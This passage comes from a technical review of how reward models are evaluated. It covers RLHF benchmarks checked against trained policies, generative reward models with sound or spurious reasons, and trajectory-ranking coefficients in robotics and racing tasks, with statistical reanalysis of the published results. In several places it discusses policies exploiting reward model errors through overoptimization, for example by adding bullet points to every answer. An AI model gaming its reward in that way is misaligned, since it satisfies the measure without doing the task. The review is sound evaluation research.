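Another team found a larger effect in mathematics. Their benchmark, presented in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, compares one solution with many others instead of with a single alternative. Its scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench's correlated only weakly. The paper also recommends making right and wrong solutions look alike, so that a reward model can't pass by recognizing a style. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the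 Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach by using overoptimization to judge how to design such tests.

### Human votes as the target

A gold reward model can make the same mistakes as the reward models under test, especially when all of them start from the same language model, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead of a gold model. They used each of nine public reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from a fixed set of chosen and rejected responses. The language model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response that each reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly selected rank became the rejected one.

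Frick and colleagues then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes. The ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, so the best model would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. The model they started from was rated 1178, slightly above four of the nine trained versions. Training with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the reward models, produced the lowest-rated version.

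Frick and colleagues compared these ratings with 12 measures of reward model quality, over 12 domains. Some of the measures came from 16,038 earlier votes between answers from 20 language models. Pairwise accuracy on those votes predicted the ratings best. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, and up to 0.80 for accuracy when they gave most weight to the categories where each reward model did worst. Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value.

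This result doesn't necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues, who found accuracy and rank correlations about equally good, because the two studies' rank correlations measure different things. Wen and colleagues ranked responses to the same prompt, whereas Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 20 language models and compared that ranking with the human one. Each language model's answers appeared in about 1,600 votes, so many mistakes about individual answers cancel out. Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 67% of the votes, but its ranking of the language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking.

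DPO trains on individual pairs of responses, where mistakes don't cancel in the same way. A row-wise Pearson correlation compares the win rates between pairs of language models and involves less averaging. It predicted the ratings better than the two rank correlations but worse than accuracy. None of this is evidence against using Kendall's tau to compare responses.

The correlation of 0.77 is also weaker evidence for accuracy than it appears. With nine reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Frick and colleagues show results for 74 combinations of measure and domain, so about two positive correlations that large would be expected even if none of the combinations had any predictive value. They also warn that their result covers one language model and one training method, and that PPO may require different things from a reward model.

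Their benchmark includes a test of overoptimization that needs no gold reward model. Each reward model chose among up to 32 solutions to each programming problem, and automatic tests checked its choice. For many reward models, the share of correct choices eventually fell as the number of solutions grew. Scores on this test predicted the DPO results less well than accuracy did, but DPO uses a fixed set of responses and so gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors.

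### Good at selecting, worse at training

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n by having 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests, and with so many reward models, luck is an unlikely explanation. They used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave more right answers, which left the reward models less to choose between. The correlation may therefore be lower for the stronger models that developers care about most.

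The results with PPO were very different. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same Tulu model, which scored 54.1 before training. The table shows the range of scores in each group. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so their scores can't be compared.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with Tulu preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
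| Three built on Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with only other preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point gap on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference to the PPO results.

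The correlation for PPO depends heavily on which of these groups it includes. In the published scores for all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO is 0.72. It drops to −0.72 without the three models that Malik and colleagues deliberately made worse by flipping labels. For best-of-16, excluding those three lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.66. A benchmark can therefore appear to predict training results only because the experiment includes a few very poor reward models that no developer would have used.

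The same 17 reward models show the same pattern on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, so it isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should start from the same family of models as the policy. One comparison isolates this factor well because its three reward models, one based on Llama and two on Tulu, shared the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs. The Llama-based model did slightly better in best-of-16 (54.7, against 53.6 and 53.0) but worse in PPO (56.4, against 59.5 and 60.3).

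The reason the starting model matters is less clear. In best-of-16 the language model doesn't change, so the reward model only scores ordinary Tulu responses. PPO, however, moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues found separately that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they are built on, so a Llama-based one might reward Tulu for changes that don't improve its answers. The scale of the scores could also matter, because PPO weighs them against a KL penalty. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the Llama-based runs with one weaker penalty, but that doesn't rule out an effect of scale.

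A reward model can train a policy well without sharing its starting model, and sharing one doesn't guarantee good training. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model built on the unrelated InternLM2-7B raised Llama's rating from 1178 to 1204, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B left it at 1176. DPO may be less sensitive than PPO to a difference in starting models because it doesn't keep generating new responses that the reward model could score wrongly.

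More recent benchmarks, including *PRMB* for counseling and *Personalized RewardBench*, also report that their scores predict best-of-n results. *Personalized RewardBench* reports the same for PPO, based on six reward models. Shang and colleagues ran the broadest of the training experiments, with less encouraging results. Their 13 reward models covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, but the correlation with the gain in target reward stayed below 0.4 even for harm-aware accuracy.

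### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can have nearly the same accuracy on benchmarks and still train very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the language model Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on outside tests kept improving for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed for the one trained with RRM-32B.

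Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons the reward models give. In one of their illustrations, a reward model correctly picks the more sympathetic reply to a user upset about a failed presentation, but its stated reason is that the reply has bullet points. To find such cases, they had Gemini-3-Pro compare each reward model's reasons with a set of reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark with human reviews of the responses, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

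They then defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs for which a reward model gives both the right verdict and the right reasons. Across seven reward models, the average performance of the trained policy had a correlation of 0.947 with the fidelity score and 0.366 with accuracy on HelpSteer3.

One reward model, RRM-32B, accounts for most of that contrast. The table shows the correlations for all seven models and those calculated from the published scores without RRM-32B.

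| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preferences | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, accuracy looks like a fairly good predictor, and six reward models are too few to establish that fidelity is better. But evaluators want to catch failures like RRM-32B, and its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

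The experiment also can't isolate the effect of fidelity. Lai and colleagues had trained two of the seven reward models to give reasons that match references written by Gemini-3-Pro, and these two produced the best policies for their size. They may have done so because their reasons were sound, or because they learned more from the references about what makes a response good.

The policy learns only from the reward model's verdicts, not from its reasons. Two reward models that gave the same verdict on every training pair would train the same policy, even if their reasons differed. Sound reasons can help only by making the verdicts more likely to stay correct on new responses. A reward model that favors bullet points does well as long as the better answers happen to have them, but fails once the policy has learned to put them in every answer. No distance between orderings can detect this failure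 from the original test pairs, but one calculated on new responses from a partly trained policy might, if someone labels them.

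## Experiments in control tasks: rank agreement over trajectories

In robotics and games, an evaluator often has no gold reward model but can watch recordings of an agent and say which attempt went better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduces a score based on such judgments, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by return, which also depends on the discount factor. The coefficient is the tau-b correlation between the two sets of rankings and ranges from −1 to 1.

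The items can also be mixtures of trajectories. For example, suppose a car can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. One of the six pairs among these four items is therefore in the wrong order, and the coefficient is 0.67. Without the mixture, the reward function would have a perfect score, although its penalty for crashing is too small. The return for crashing would have to be below −90 to rank the mixture below staying parked.

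Unlike EPIC, DARD and STARC, the coefficient doesn't need the target's reward values. Someone who is still designing a reward function doesn't have these values, but can usually find a person to compare recordings.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same when the reward is multiplied by a positive number, has a constant added to it, or is shaped with a potential. The result for shaping requires the trajectories in each pair to have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise some potential reverses their order, because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return.

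The proofs also assume that trajectories never end, but real recordings are finite. If one attempt lasts 100 steps and another 200, adding 1 to every reward raises the longer one's return by more. Shaping also leaves a remainder, the discounted potential of the last state. After 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, that potential still has a weight of 0.13.

### Choosing a reward function

Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tried the coefficient in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. The agent tries to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. The table shows how often they picked the one that trained better policies and how demanding they found the task, on a scale from 1 to 7.

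| Information | Better choice | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

However, the researchers ranked the trajectories by hunger-free steps instead of asking a human expert, and they judged the trained policies by the same measure. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use the coefficient, but not that human rankings are good enough to calculate it from. The choices between reward functions were also easy to make with such a score, since in 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two hunger-free steps, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one.

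Muslimani and colleagues also checked whether 12 trajectories are enough. They ranked 54 reward functions by their coefficients on 12 trajectories and again on 1,200. The two rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.83, so about 91% of the pairs of reward functions were in the same order. With 25 trajectories, tau rose to 0.93.

### Tuning eight weights

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a harder task and real human judgments in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Another 11 practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function. Six of them saw the coefficient for each set of weights they tried, and five did not.

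Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a lower workload (2.81 versus 4.07). The evidence on landings is weak because, in the second group, one participant's agents nearly always landed on the pad and the other four participants' agents never did. The reported p-value of 0.042 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the published scores gives 0.08.

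Across all 11 participants, the coefficient had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the success rate, so it was informative, but there were some striking exceptions.

| Reward function | Coefficient | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| The participants' highest coefficient | 0.81 | 99% |
| A bonus for landing and nothing else | 0.73 | 17% |
| A participant who did not see the coefficient | 0.68 | 0% |
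| Lunar Lander's default | 0.62 | 100% |

The reward with only a landing bonus ranks landings above crashes, but gives the agent no guidance until it first lands. The default reward also rewards getting closer, slowing down and staying upright. Rankings of finished attempts don't measure how easily an agent can learn, and the coefficient ignores shaping by design, though developers add shaping to make learning easier. The default may also score lower because of pairs that matter little for landing. For instance, the judge preferred a quick crash to a long hover followed by a crash, and the coefficient gives that pair as much weight as a pair with a landing and a crash.

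### From a score to a training loss

Tuning the weights by hand was slow even with the coefficient, taking 44 adjustments on average, so Muslimani and colleagues had a computer find them. The coefficient can't serve directly as a training loss because it changes only when a pair switches order. A small change in the weights usually doesn't reorder any pair, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to improve the weights.

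Their solution, Soft-TAC, replaces the jump with a smooth curve. Let y be 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory of a pair and −1 if they prefer the second, and let ΔG be the first trajectory's return minus the second's. The loss is

1 − average of [y × tanh(α × ΔG)]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As α grows, the rise approaches a jump at zero and, if there are no ties, the average approaches the coefficient. The experiments used α = 1.

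The usual alternative is cross-entropy, the Bradley-Terry loss. The two losses differ most on pairs that the reward function puts in the wrong order by a large margin. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the gap in returns, where a positive gap means the pair is in the right order.

| Gap in returns | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
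| −2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| −8 | 0.9997 | 0.0000005 |

Soft-TAC has almost no slope at a gap of −8, so training barely changes such a pair. This helps if the label is wrong, since one bad label can't undo what the model learned from the others, but if the label is right, it makes the worst mistakes the hardest to correct. Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong labels don't change the best solution if each label is more likely right than wrong and some reward function fits all the correct labels. The proof covers only the limit of infinite α, where the slope also disappears.

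### Results against cross-entropy

In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, against 50% for cross-entropy. With ten training runs each, the difference was not significant. Two other simulated robot tasks, Reacher and Hopper, used ratings from several people. Soft-TAC gave better results for six of seven people in Reacher and three of six in Hopper, but neither difference was significant.

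The clearest result came from the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. To teach fast driving, the researchers labeled 1,429 pairs of trajectories by lap time and learned only the weight for progress along the track, keeping the other weights fixed.

| | Default | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on progress | 1 | about 0.5 | 3.9 to 8.2 |
| Coefficient | not reported | 0.965 | 0.97 |
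| Average lap time (seconds) | 276.0 | 277.7 | 270.7 |

Soft-TAC was significantly faster than cross-entropy, by seven seconds, but their coefficients differ by only 0.005, which corresponds to a handful of the 1,429 pairs. The speed must come from Soft-TAC's larger weight, since the two reward functions differ in nothing else, and setting that weight to 7 by hand would give the same result. Cross-entropy kept the weight low because the gradient from the pairs it ordered wrongly, which lowers the weight, balanced the gradient from the other pairs, which raises it.

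The researchers also used 118 preferences to teach aggressive and timid driving. Aggressive agents trained with Soft-TAC left the track about twice as often as those trained with cross-entropy (7.9 times against 3.9), but finished in about the same position. Timid agents trained with Soft-TAC had fewer collisions (1.0 against 2.5), but none of the differences from cross-entropy in the timid runs was significant after correction for multiple tests.

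The reward functions for timid driving had coefficients of about −0.27, so they put nearly two thirds of the pairs in the wrong order. The fixed part of the reward function rewarded progress, and the learned weights could not be negative, so no available setting matched the preferences well. The agents still drove timidly, partly because a heavier penalty for collisions was enough to change their behavior, and partly because the researchers picked the most timid versions of each agent from its training run, as they did for every method.

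### When the score becomes the target

As with EPIC, a good score is no longer independent evidence once developers have trained on it. They should set some pairs aside for testing, but that only detects overfitting to particular pairs, not what the coefficient leaves out. In Lunar Lander, the rewards learned with Soft-TAC and cross-entropy had average coefficients of 0.84 and 0.83, compared with 0.62 for the default reward, yet only the default reward produced a successful landing every time.

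Unlike the coefficient, Soft-TAC also depends on the scale of the reward weights. If all pairs are in the right order, doubling every weight leaves the coefficient at 1 but lowers the loss. This is harmless when all the weights grow by the same factor, but in Gran Turismo one weight grew while the others stayed fixed, which changed the agent's objective.

### How many preferences a filter needs

A less risky use of the coefficient is to discard bad reward functions before training agents on them. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model writes ten reward functions from a text description. The system trains agents on the five with the highest coefficients, and a second model compares recordings of those agents to choose the best. A person then comments on the winner, and the cycle repeats. A full run has four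 rounds.

In three of ten runs, the final agent had a better average finishing place than GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward function designed by experts. A simpler system that wrote and trained one reward function per round did so in one of ten.

The filter probably contributed little to that success. Ma and colleagues pooled all 400 preferences from their runs and tested whether the reward function with the higher coefficient also trained the preferred agent. The coefficient predicted this clearly better than chance only when it was calculated from about 100 preferences or more. Each round of a run added ten preferences, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last. The true threshold may be higher, because the preferences used to calculate the coefficient were also in the set used to test it.

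Sampling error explains much of this. If a reward function agrees with 75% of all preferences, its coefficient is 0.5. With ten independent pairs, the coefficient's standard error is 0.27, so the filter can easily discard a good reward function and keep a mediocre one. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.09. In practice, ten pairs from five agents contain less information than ten independent pairs. The labels were also imperfect. The model that compared the agents agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time.

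Muslimani and colleagues call the coefficient robust to small samples because its average over 30 random samples hardly changed as the sample size increased from 25 to 100 preferences. But a developer has only one sample, and the error in that sample could be large even if errors cancel in the average over many.

### Ranking policies automatically

The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient aims to get more information from the same comparisons. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, start with pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories and assume that the preferred ones all come from an optimal expert. The method has four steps:

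1. Estimate the expert's action values, meaning the return from taking an action and then following the expert.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Shift the policy repeatedly toward actions with high expert values, saving versions along the way.
4. Rank the saved policies by their average return under the reward function, and calculate the Spearman correlation with the order in which they appeared.

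The method needs no target reward, and nobody has to rank the policies. It still needs labels that separate good trajectories from bad ones, and an environment or simulator to run the policies in.

The table compares three measures on DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. STARC had access to the target reward.

| Reward function | STARC distance | Trajectory coefficient | Policy coefficient |
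|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Target with shaping | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Constant | 1.60 | −1.00 | −0.94 |

The policy coefficient is the only one of the three that puts the rewards in the intended order. It did so again in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. STARC should give the shaped target a distance of zero, so the 1.32 it gave presumably comes from error in estimating the distance from samples.

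The comparison is less fair to the trajectory coefficient. Every pair consisted of an expert and a policy of medium skill, and any sensible reward function ranks such a pair correctly. The coefficient's inventors recommend using a varied set of trajectories. The coefficient might have given equally fine-grained scores on pairs of the automatically ranked policies, so the advantage may come from the new policies rather than the formula.

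The last row is also odd, because a constant reward contains no information and should score about zero. The likely reason is that better policies finish sooner and so collect the constant fewer times. A constant penalty would then score 0.94. Wang and colleagues state that adding a constant to a reward function never changes its score, but this can't be true when attempts differ in length, since a large enough constant would outweigh the rest of the reward.

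### Does the series always improve?

The method depends on each saved policy being better than the one before. Wang and colleagues state that every update raises the policy's value from every state. But the updates use the expert's action values, which assume that the expert takes over after the next action. An update can therefore make a weaker policy worse by favoring actions that help only if the expert takes over afterwards.

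For example, suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 5 or enter a maze, where turning right is worth 10 and turning the wrong way is worth nothing. The expert always enters and turns right, so its action values are 10 for entering and 5 for the safe option. The first policy enters 10% of the time but turns right only 1% of the time, so its average return is 4.51. Each update multiplies an action's probability by e^(value/10), a moderate step size, and then rescales the probabilities. The average return changes as follows.

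| Updates | Enters | Turns right | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 4.51 |
| 1 | 15% | 3% | 4.27 |
| 2 | 23% | 7% | 4.00 |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 3.90 |
| 4 | 45% | 36% | 4.35 |
| 5 | 58% | 60% | 5.57 |
| 6 | 69% | 80% | 7.09 |

The policy learns to enter the maze before it can find its way through. The first three updates make it worse, though it eventually approaches the expert. If the evaluator used these seven policies, even the target reward would score only 0.5.

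Such dips were rare or small in the published experiments, where the target reward scored 0.98 and 0.99. But those tests were favorable, because the rejected trajectories came from an earlier stage of the expert's own training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also fails when there is too little data to estimate the expert's values accurately. An evaluator without a target reward can't calculate the policies' true values, so they may not notice that the series is out of order.
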